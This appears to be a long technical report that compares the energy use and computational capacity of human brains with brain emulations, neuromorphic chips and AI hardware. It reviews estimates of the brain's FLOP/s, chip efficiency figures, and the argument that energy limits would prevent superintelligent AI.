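# The Energy Efficiency of Brains and AI, and What It Means for Competition Between Them

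## What is being compared and how energy is counted

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the data centres that train and run large AI models draw many megawatts. Engineers compare the two to find ways to make computing use less electricity. Forecasters want to know whether a shortage of energy will stop AI from passing human ability and, if not, whether people could still compete with AI for work. The comparison also bears on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of its length range from weeks to decades.

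This report compares four systems: the living brain, a computer emulation of a brain, neuromorphic chips (which copy some of the brain's features in silicon) and trained AI systems such as chatbots. The fair basis for comparing them is useful cognition, which counts the results of mental work, such as a correct translation or a working program, rather than the operations that produce them. Most published figures instead measure something easier to quantify, such as the power a machine draws or the arithmetic it does per second.

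### Units

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is one joule per second, so a 20 W brain uses 20 joules every second. Electricity is billed in watt-hours, and one watt-hour is the energy used by running at one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules. A phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours, enough to power a 20 W brain for 45 minutes. Over a day, that brain uses 0.48 kilowatt-hours, or about 413 food calories.

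A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. A person with a pocket calculator can do perhaps one every five seconds, or 0.2 FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) reports that Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, performs 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s using 21 megawatts. Dividing speed by power gives FLOP per joule, the usual measure of hardware efficiency. For Frontier this is about 8 × 10^10, or 80 billion operations per joule. "Compute" means the amount of computation available or used. Forecasters often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the compute of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip from 2022. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

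Brains do not perform floating-point operations (FLOPs). Stiefel and Coggan warn that rating a nervous system in FLOP/s may simply be a mismeasurement, and attempts to do so have produced estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude.

Training is the one-time process of building an AI model from data, and inference is running the finished model to do work. Zador and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, put the energy used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A 20 W brain would take some 5,700 years to use that much. Inference uses energy in much smaller amounts. Chopra, in *Your brain runs on a light bulb*, gives the power draw of an H100 chip as about 700 W, so running one for ten seconds uses about 2 watt-hours, which a brain uses in six minutes.

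A simple relation connects these units to useful cognition:

energy per task = operations per task ÷ operations per joule

Better chips raise the number of operations per joule, while better algorithms lower the number of operations per task, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) formalizes this idea by multiplying the number of bit operations an algorithm needs by a hardware overhead factor, F, which covers memory traffic and control and is much larger for a general-purpose processor than for a graphics chip. The bound on energy per unit of intelligence rises with F and falls with the algorithm's yield. Once engineers have brought F down to 1, only a better algorithm can save more energy.

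### The four systems

A human brain is a network of roughly 100 billion nerve cells, or neurons. Each neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes or action potentials, along an output fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it releases chemicals that excite or inhibit other neurons.

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity closely enough to behave as that brain would. Emulating a person's brain produces an emulated person. The computation required depends on how much biological detail the model needs. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, compares two ways to simulate a neuron for one millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which track the electric currents through the cell's membrane, take about 1,200 FLOP for each simulated piece of the cell. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. Sandberg thinks the simplified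 model might suffice, in which case emulation would take about one-ninetieth of the computation.

Neuromorphic chips copy features of the brain, such as sparse spikes and memory placed beside computation. An ordinary AI chip multiplies large tables of numbers in full, even when most entries don't matter to the result. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, describe Intel's Loihi 2 as a neuromorphic chip whose artificial neurons compute and communicate through spikes, which reduces power use. The term "neuromorphic" describes only the hardware, which could run a brain emulation or a network unrelated to any real brain.

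An AI system is trained on data, not copied from a particular brain. It may be called a "neural" network, but its units add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function, and they have little in common with the physiology of nerve cells. Training can produce any procedure that gets good results.

That freedom is the main reason to expect the same mental work to take very different amounts of energy. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items. A computer does it in memory in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour because human thought handles each item through slow and highly redundant machinery. An emulated person would also use the slow method, since the emulation has to reproduce all the neural firing behind each comparison. A trained system could in principle use something closer to the computer's method. Brains can also have the advantage. Chiel and colleagues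 give the example of driving to work, which is harder for machines than enthusiasts expected. Sandberg treats the brain's efficiency as proof only that a system so efficient can exist. Other systems could do the same tasks with far less energy, or with far more.

### The brain's energy budget

The reference books collected in Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* put a typical adult body's power use at about 100 W and the brain's share at 20%, which gives the familiar 20 W for an organ that makes up about 2% of body weight. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025), a review of brain-imaging and physiological studies, uses a lower figure of about 17 W, and Stiefel and Coggan use 12 W. This spread hardly matters in disputes over factors of a thousand or a million.

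The 17 W figure counts the energy in the glucose that the brain takes up, and most of that energy never does any work in a cell. The neuroscientists William Levy and Victoria Calvert traced this energy in an audit centred on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), a paper on simulated sleep in spiking networks, summarises their totals. About 11% of the 17.0 W is in glucose that the brain does not oxidise. Another 8.89 W is lost as heat while cells turn the rest into ATP, the molecule that powers work inside them. That leaves 6.19 W of usable ATP. The grey matter of the cortex, where the cell bodies and most synapses lie, receives 3.09 W. The white matter, the long fibres between regions, receives 1.85 W, and the rest of the brain receives about 1.25 W.

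Levy and Calvert also separated computing, which is what a neuron does locally with its inputs, from signalling, which is sending the result onward by spikes and transmitter release. Signalling in the cortex uses about 35 times as much energy as computing, a ratio that Jamadar and colleagues repeat as an upper figure. If the two activities together consumed all 4.94 W that reaches grey and white matter, a ratio of 35 would leave less than 0.14 W for computing. Using that figure instead of 20 W makes the brain look much more efficient, but the comparison is fair only if the machine's data traffic is also left out.

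Moving data also dominates energy use on a chip. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. Some chip designers place memory beside computation to try to reduce the energy used in fetching.

Jamadar and colleagues divide the brain's energy budget differently. They attribute about 70% of grey matter's energy use to neuronal signalling, defined broadly to include the receiving cell's response, and the rest to keeping cells alive, electrically charged and in repair. In white matter, signalling accounts for only 18%.

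Jamadar and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5% more energy than resting, which is less than one extra watt for a 17 W brain. It comes from comparing people at rest with people working on a task. Researchers inject volunteers with a radioactively labelled relative of glucose, which gets trapped in active cells, and use a PET scanner to see where it collects. Often they record blood flow with MRI at the same time. The result did not surprise specialists. Raichle (2015), in *The restless brain*, had already given a figure of "often less than 5%" and traced the observation back more than half a century. Twenty days of persistent focus use about one extra day's worth of brain energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*

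The full 17 to 20 W is a sounder figure for a brain at work than the one watt that a task adds, because the other 95% isn't just overhead. Raichle reports estimates that 60–80% of the resting brain's energy goes to signalling, though he advises caution about their basis. The brain's background activity includes consolidating memories and regulating the body. Jamadar and colleagues add that a quieter brain would respond sluggishly to a new task, so part of the energy used at rest keeps the brain ready.

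### Where to draw the boundary

Any ratio between brain and machine depends on what each side of the account includes. Take a single H100 at 700 W and leave aside how much useful work it does. It draws about 110 times as much as the brain's 6.19 W of ATP, 35 times as much as a 20 W brain, and 7 times as much as a 100 W body. For a question about computing devices, the brain alone is a reasonable choice. For a question about labour it is not, because no employer can hire a brain without the heart and lungs that supply it. The author of *Brain efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this point in a comment beneath it: an AI instance running on one kilowatt would be 100 times less efficient than the brain but only 10 times less efficient than the whole body. (The comment assumes a 10 W brain. At 20 W the factor of 100 falls to 50.)

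The human figure rises again when the whole week's energy is divided over working hours. A body uses 100 W through all 168 hours of the week, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each hour of work takes the equivalent of 420 W in food. Twenty years of upbringing at the full adult rate would take 17.5 megawatt-hours, which is an overestimate because children are smaller. Spread over forty years of full-time work, it adds at most 210 W to each working hour, bringing the total to about 630 W, not far below the draw of the chip. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that the brain accounts for up to half of the body's basic energy needs in early childhood, and *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives 75% for newborns.

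Growing, transporting, refrigerating and cooking food also uses fuel and electricity. If, purely for illustration, this takes five joules for each joule of food eaten, a 100 W body requires 600 W in total, including the energy in the food. The 630 W figure for a working hour then becomes nearly 3,800 W.

The energy counted for a machine also grows as more of what supports it is included. Chips need memory, networking, power conversion and cooling, so a data centre uses more energy than its processors alone. Training adds more, but the amount per task depends on how much work the model goes on to do. The 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3 equal the food energy needed to raise at least 57 people, but a single training run serves every copy of the model, whereas raising a person produces one mind. Spread over a billion tasks, 1,000 megawatt-hours adds one watt-hour to each, and over a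 thousand tasks it adds one megawatt-hour to each. The energy used to make a chip likewise adds little per task if the chip runs hard for years and a lot if it stands idle.

Comparisons between one brain and one very large machine mix up these boundaries. Chiel and colleagues correctly note that the brain uses over a million times less power than the world's largest supercomputer. Jamadar and colleagues compare the brain's 17 W with a computing cluster's roughly 2 megawatts and call the gap up to six orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 120,000, or five orders of magnitude. Such machines may serve thousands of users at once, so the energy used per finished task cannot be worked out from the gap in power.

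### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a floor under the energy cost of one kind of operation, the erasing of information. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least

E = k T ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 2.968 × 10^-21 joules. The physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), adds that this formula holds for a special case: a bit with two equally likely states, in contact with a single reservoir of heat. Other cases need other formulas.

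Commercial chips erase information as they work, so the limit applies to them. Reversible computing, which avoids erasure, could in principle go below it. Stiefel and Coggan doubt that it could do so at useful speeds, and Sandberg notes that correcting errors would still require energy.

Neurons and chips both use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. According to the same 2020 paper on pyramidal neurons, one spike uses 23.28 × 10^-12 joules, enough for 7.8 billion erasures at the limit. The 20-femtojoule addition on a chip uses enough for nearly seven million. The limit also means that a conventional computer running at body temperature on the brain's 20 W could perform at most 6.7 × 10^21 erasures per second. Sandberg gives a higher maximum, 1.6 × 10^22, because he puts the limit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half of what the formula gives.

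## How much computation the human brain does

Physiologists know the brain's power draw to within a factor of two, but estimates of how much computation it does differ by factors of many thousands. Neurons don't perform FLOPs, so every estimate depends on what researchers decide to count instead.

Many later writers start from Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to forecast when AI would match people at various tasks. He consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any mental task the brain can do, given the right software.

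That is a different question from how many FLOP/s the brain "has". Carlsmith compares it to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. Calculating how many bricks would do the job of the steel gives a sufficient number, but a better design might need far fewer.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The summary that Open Philanthropy published gives these ranges:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
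|---|---|---|
| Model the brain's mechanisms | Spikes arriving at synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Match a brain function with a program | Retina, simple edge and motion detection | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| | Retina, neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| | Visual cortex, an image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limits | 20 W at the Landauer limit | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
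| Communication | Comparison with one 2017-era AI chip | 10^14 or less |
| | Comparison with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith puts most weight on the first method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the signals between neurons. The main calculation is a single multiplication:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and the average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second. In the simplest models, each spike that reaches a synapse adds a fixed amount to a running total in the receiving neuron, and this addition takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real effect is more complicated. Multiplying these figures gives a range from 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s to 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. With 10^14 synapses, one spike per second and 10 FLOP per spike at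 each synapse, the estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s.

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which over 10^11 neurons again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Of the two neuron models from the previous section, Izhikevich's falls within the per-neuron range at 13,000 FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model slightly exceeds it at about 1.2 million if the whole cell is treated as one piece. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits in the same range, partly because many of the changes behind it are slow. He also expects chemical signals and other kinds of cell to add little, since they tend to be slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

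Several of these choices could be wrong. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update. A neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues built in 2020 to imitate a single neuron could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger, though he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have already leaned that way.

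The second method starts with the computation a program needs to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second would reproduce the retina's detection of edges and motion. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's estimate by this range gives the first retina row in the table. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its output spikes use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling up from those figures gives far higher totals.

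For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts with an image classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He guesses that matching their accuracy would take 100 times more, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that recognising pictures occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and changing them moves the estimate across more than four orders of magnitude.

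The energy method starts from Landauer's limit, under which a 20 W conventional computer can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, and converts this into FLOP/s. The result is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erases one bit, 10^21 if each erases 8 bits, and 10^19 if each erases as many as in today's multiplier circuits. This bound is weaker than it looks, because the brain could in theory erase very few bits, and a computer might then need more FLOPs to imitate it than the brain makes erasures. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOPs needed to imitate it.

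Carlsmith gives the communication method the least attention. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, guessed that the brain moves information about as well as an Nvidia V100 chip, or somewhat worse. A V100 performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how fast the brain passes signals along its connections, multiplied that by the ratio of FLOP/s to signaling speed in supercomputers, and got a figure at least a hundred times higher than the V100's.

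Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He describes these as personal judgements based on a range of rough calculations.

### Byrnes's lower estimate

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks even 10^15 FLOP/s is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argues for a lower value for each term in Carlsmith's multiplication. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15, which he traces to an unexplained number in a talk and to generous rounding. He thinks the average synapse receives a spike closer to once every ten seconds than once a second. He is comfortable with 1 FLOP per spike because one plausible account of what a neuron's input branches do amounts to simple AND and OR logic. Together these estimates give 10^13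 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

Byrnes then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it directly for a chip, without simulating the neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes vastly longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. He later added the example of a programmer whose perfectly faithful software copy of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz, strained a 3 gigahertz PC. Rougher copies had run the same games well enough on 25 megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

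Byrnes suggests that this saving might be a factor of 100, but acknowledges that he doesn't justify the number. His estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, which he calls a very conservative upper bound, doesn't depend on it. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gives 75% odds that a single gaming PC could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people have known how to build such an AI for a few years. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a less demanding standard of human parity.

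In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes went further and guessed that one gaming card could also train such a system from scratch. His guess is about a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, so the performance of current models can't directly test it.

### Sparse operations and memory traffic

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Brain efficiency*, replied to Byrnes in a comment on the 2023 essay. He accepts about 10^14 synaptic events per second as a middle estimate but denies that a graphics card rated at 10^14 FLOP/s could process that many. The card reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers with few zeros. A table of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros, and the card would multiply those too. Cannell estimates that it would need to process 10^15 entries 100 times a second, or 10^17 FLOP/s, to reproduce 10^14 useful events per second.

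His second objection concerns memory. A graphics card reduces memory traffic by fetching a number once and using it many times, for instance to serve many users together, but a card running a single mind would use most numbers only once per step. Cannell allows about one byte of traffic per operation, or 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can move 10^12 bytes per second, so running the mind would take 100 cards.

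Newer hardware has narrowed that gap, but storage remains a problem. NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 19.2 × 10^12 bytes per second for Rubin, its current data-centre chip, so about five of them could carry Cannell's traffic. But each chip holds only 288 gigabytes, and at one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fill about 350 chips. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) makes a similar comparison, using measurements of how finely synapses vary in strength, which suggest that each synapse stores 4.7 bits. On that estimate the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the chip with the most memory among the 170 AI chips surveyed.

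Byrnes replies that an AI need not store every synapse. He notes that language models of about 100 gigabytes hold far more facts than any person does, and he first estimated that an adult brain holds at most 10 gigabytes of useful learned information. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised some 9,000 books. The higher figure would not fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, but it would easily fit on one Rubin chip. Cannell answers that a computer must do more work to answer each question when its information is compressed, and that the brain may use so many synapses to avoid that work.

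Byrnes and Cannell tested this against GPT-3 because the language areas of the cortex do something comparable. Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 needs about a tenth as many FLOPs as those areas for a similar amount of "thinking". Cannell estimated that they need roughly the same number. If either is right, the brain's huge number of synapses does not greatly reduce the arithmetic it has to do. But the comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to about 0.3 seconds of human thought, which neither of them measured.

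The memory problem also affects ordinary AI work. Carlsmith's report warned that FLOP/s are often not the bottleneck. For example, Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections in a brain simulation, so he had to regenerate them at every step. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), chips' FLOP/s have grown threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. A November 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI's running list of findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. Epoch's measure of capacity includes memory and communication between chips, so a count of FLOP/s alone would have understated the growth.

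### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 as its benchmark for counting possible AI minds. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and attributes the spread to what researchers choose to include. Counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end. Adding the processing in a neuron's input branches, and then the slower chemical signals, raises the total by orders of magnitude.

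The highest of the new figures comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which models the brain as a computer. It gives a range of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, though a second calculation in the same paper, which is supposed to be equivalent, gives 6.24 × 10^18. The first range is equal to 1 to 20 million FLOP/s for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, so its low end is about the top of Carlsmith's budget for a neuron. Reproducing a brain's physiology in detail could take far more computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists older estimates of up to 10^25 FLOP/s for emulation.

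### The brain's FLOP per joule against current chips

At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 W, the brain's efficiency would be 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Strictly, this is the efficiency a computer would need to match the brain on 20 W, if matching it takes 10^15 FLOP/s.

A chip's energy efficiency depends heavily on the precision of the numbers it computes with. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and multiplying two of them uses much less energy than multiplying two 16-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200, a chip from 2024, at 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic. Sharma gives its power draw as roughly 1 kilowatt, so it performs about 10^13 FLOP per joule.

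Its successor, Rubin, is more efficient. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips give 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, or 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule for the whole site. This falls to 7 × 10^12 with 8-bit numbers and 1.6 × 10^12 with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists up to 1.4 × 10^12 in 16-bit arithmetic for the H100 chip alone, so much of the recent gain came from using shorter numbers. Four-bit arithmetic seems a fair match for the brain if synapses really store about 4.7 bits.

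| Brain's FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP per joule | Against 10^13 (B200) | Against 1.4 × 10^13 (Rubin site) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | Chip 20 times better | Chip 28 times better |
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | Chip 2 times better | Chip 3 times better |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | Brain 5 times better | Brain 4 times better |
| 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | Brain 50 times better | Brain 36 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | Brain 500 times better | Brain 360 times better |

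Carlsmith's main range puts the brain between 28 times less energy-efficient than current hardware and 360 times more efficient. A Rubin site would need 0.7 W to supply 10^13 FLOP/s, 71 W for 10^15 and about 7 kW for 10^17.

The Rubin figures are for a whole site, while the 20 W is for the brain alone. If the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, counting the whole body's 100 W lowers its efficiency to 10^13 FLOP per joule, slightly below the Rubin site's. However, the Rubin figures are peak speeds, and chips running real programs spend much of their time waiting for data. Sharma therefore assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule in practice, which makes the brain 50 to 5,000 times more efficient. Sharma also writes that the cortex outperforms hundreds to thousands of watts of AI hardware at pattern recognition, but infers this from the assumed FLOP/s, without testing people against machines.

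Olin-Ammentorp avoids part of the conversion by counting only synaptic events. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.7 spikes per second and 20 W, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 chips in his survey fell below the lower figure, and he expected the gap to close over the next decade. The Rubin site's 14 trillion FLOP per joule is already within this range, and would still be if each synaptic operation counted as two FLOPs (one multiplication and one addition).

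### A lifetime of learning

The same figures give a rough answer to how much computation it takes to educate a person. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Stopping at age 20 lowers this only to 6 × 10^23. The uncertainty in FLOP/s matters much more, since Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 gives lifetime totals of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters have used the lifetime figure as a guide to how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. Cannell estimates that training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of a human lifetime at 10^15 FLOP/s, yet GPT-3 was much less capable than an educated adult.

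One reason is that the figure assumes a learning method as good as the brain's. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing itself 4.9 million times, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. The figure also leaves out the thinking that teachers and writers did over their own lifetimes to produce what the learner is taught.

Relative to the work that follows, human learning may also take far less computation than AI training. Byrnes writes that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate that the same ratio could be several hundred million. He attributes one explanation to the researcher Carl Shulman: a brain with so many synapses would ideally learn for millions of years, but early humans would have died long before then. Byrnes thinks this is at most part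 of the answer.

The largest omission is evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn. A single human-sized brain running for 500 million years, roughly as long as animals have had nervous systems, would perform 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP. Natural selection acted on enormous populations, though mostly of animals with much smaller brains. If evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, as some researchers believe, a newborn's brain is already heavily trained and 10^24 FLOP covers only the last stage of its training.

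Byrnes doubts this, because everything evolution passes on about the brain's design has to fit in the genome. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate for the synapses is nearly 80,000 times larger, so genes cannot specify most connections one by one. Byrnes thinks they supply something more like the code for a learning algorithm, which a small team of programmers might reproduce by trial and error without repeating evolution's search.

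## The view that energy costs will prevent superhuman AI

By most of the estimates above, current chips are at worst a few thousand times less energy-efficient than the brain. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan estimate that they are 27 trillion times less efficient. They conclude that a machine more intelligent than humanity would need more power than any country could supply if it were built from semiconductor chips. They accept that such a machine is possible in principle, and suggest that one made of large organic molecules might compute as efficiently as a brain.

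Their case rests on the premise that a machine can match human intelligence only by doing equally complex computation in the same time. They compare thinking to pulling a cart, which takes the same work over a given distance whether an ox or a car pulls it. On this view, even a very clever program could not avoid the energy requirement. They also don't count success in a limited domain, such as producing text or finding a way through a maze, as human-level intelligence.

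### The ERASI equation

Stiefel and Coggan calculate the power needed with what they call the ERASI equation, for "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

E_brain is the power of one human brain, which they take to be 12 W. The factor f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and s is the margin by which it has to beat them.

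Almost all the difficulty is in f. Stiefel and Coggan derive it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort, now closed, to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The simulation takes so much computation because of this detail. Modelling a single neuron takes around 20,000 differential equations, according to TOP500's *Blue Brain Project Installs HPE Supercomputer*. One run simulated 10 million cortical neurons. The processors drew 270 kW and needed more than eight hours to compute one second of brain activity, about 30,000 times slower than real time.

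Stiefel and Coggan scale this up in proportion to the number of neurons. Simulating a whole mouse brain, with 10^8 neurons, would take 2.7 MW. A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 GW, nearly the output of three large nuclear reactors. At that power, the simulation would run 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Running it at normal speed would take about 80 terawatts (TW), or 80 trillion watts. All the power stations in the United States had a combined capacity of 1.2 TW in February 2022.

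They calculate f by dividing 2.7 GW by the brain's 12 W, which they say gives 9 × 10^8, and multiplying by 30,000 to correct for speed, for a result of 2.7 × 10^13. But 2.7 GW divided by 12 W is 2.25 × 10^8, so f should be four times smaller, though this does not change their conclusion.

For G they use 8 billion, the world's population, because human technology is the work of the whole species and groups solve problems that individuals cannot. For s they use 3, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and people often imagine a superintelligence standing to us as we stand to apes. The full calculation is:

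12 W × 2.7 × 10^13 × 8 × 10^9 × 3 = 7.8 × 10^24 W

This is about 2% of the Sun's total output. Even a machine that had to beat only one person (G = 1) would need 9.7 × 10^14 W, about 800 times US capacity.

Stiefel and Coggan think f is an underestimate because the Blue Brain model left out much of what neurons do, including the changes in synapses that underlie learning, and because the brain uses part of its 12 W for upkeep rather than computing. They also doubt that other hardware will help. Optical links would reduce the energy needed to move data but not the energy needed to compute, and quantum computers are too small.

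The answer depends heavily on the inputs. A preprint version of the paper, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets G at only 8 million, because Stiefel and Coggan reasoned that 1% of people plan and coordinate human affairs and spend a tenth of their lives doing it. It also uses a slowdown ten times larger than the published version does. Together these differences make the preprint's result a hundred times lower, at 7.8 × 10^22 W.

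Both versions allow that an imitation of the brain without precise biological detail might use a thousand times less energy. Stiefel and Coggan say this would reduce the problem without solving it. But on their published figures, a machine that beats one person would then need 0.97 TW, which is less than US generating capacity in 2022. Powering it would be extremely expensive, but the claim that nobody could do so depends on G being large.

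### The 2026 restatement

Coggan returned to the argument with Hillel Chiel and five other researchers in the journal *Biological Cybernetics*. They adapted their article from a white paper they had sent to the US government, which had asked for advice on its AI research strategy. The article repeats the ERASI result with the same inputs and applies it to *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast featuring a superintelligent system called Agent 4. Chiel and colleagues call the progress Agent 4 represents "very likely physically impossible" with current chip designs, on energy grounds alone. They offer no separate calculation for Agent 4, so this claim depends entirely on the 2023 equation.

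They also argue that AI companies are already using exponentially more energy for small gains, and cite an energy cost of $700,000 a day for ChatGPT 3.5. For a service with 100 million daily users, that would be less than one cent per user per day.

More usefully, Chiel and colleagues offer a physical reason for the gap in energy efficiency between chips and brains. The tables that an AI chip multiplies have an entry for every possible connection, so the chip's energy use grows with the square of the number of artificial neurons. A brain's energy use grows only in proportion to its neurons, because each one connects to a small fraction of the others and most are silent at any moment. They suggest copying this sparseness, switching off circuits that a task does not need, and training on fewer examples. They warn that today's AI chips would gain little from most of these ideas, because engineers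 designed them for dense arithmetic.

They also concede that we may not know exactly how efficient the brain is until someone defines a biological equivalent of the FLOP. This weakens the equation. Without that unit, f compares the brain with a simulation of the brain, and there is no independent way to tell how much of the simulated detail the brain needs to think.

### Sandberg's objection

Anders Sandberg answered a similar argument in 2016. The physicist Lawrence Krauss had written that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 TW, compared with about 10 W for the brain, and that chips would take some 120 years to close the gap. Sandberg calculated that, because the world's computers then used an average of about 25 nanojoules per operation, Krauss's figure implied 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain.

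The average also included many old, inefficient machines. Sandberg notes that the Titan X, a graphics card of the time, used 0.04 nanojoules per FLOP, so the same computation would have taken 16 GW on that card instead of 10 TW. In a Rubin data centre, at 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, it would take 250 MW. That is 40,000 times less than Krauss estimated eleven years ago, even if the brain does as much computation as he assumed.

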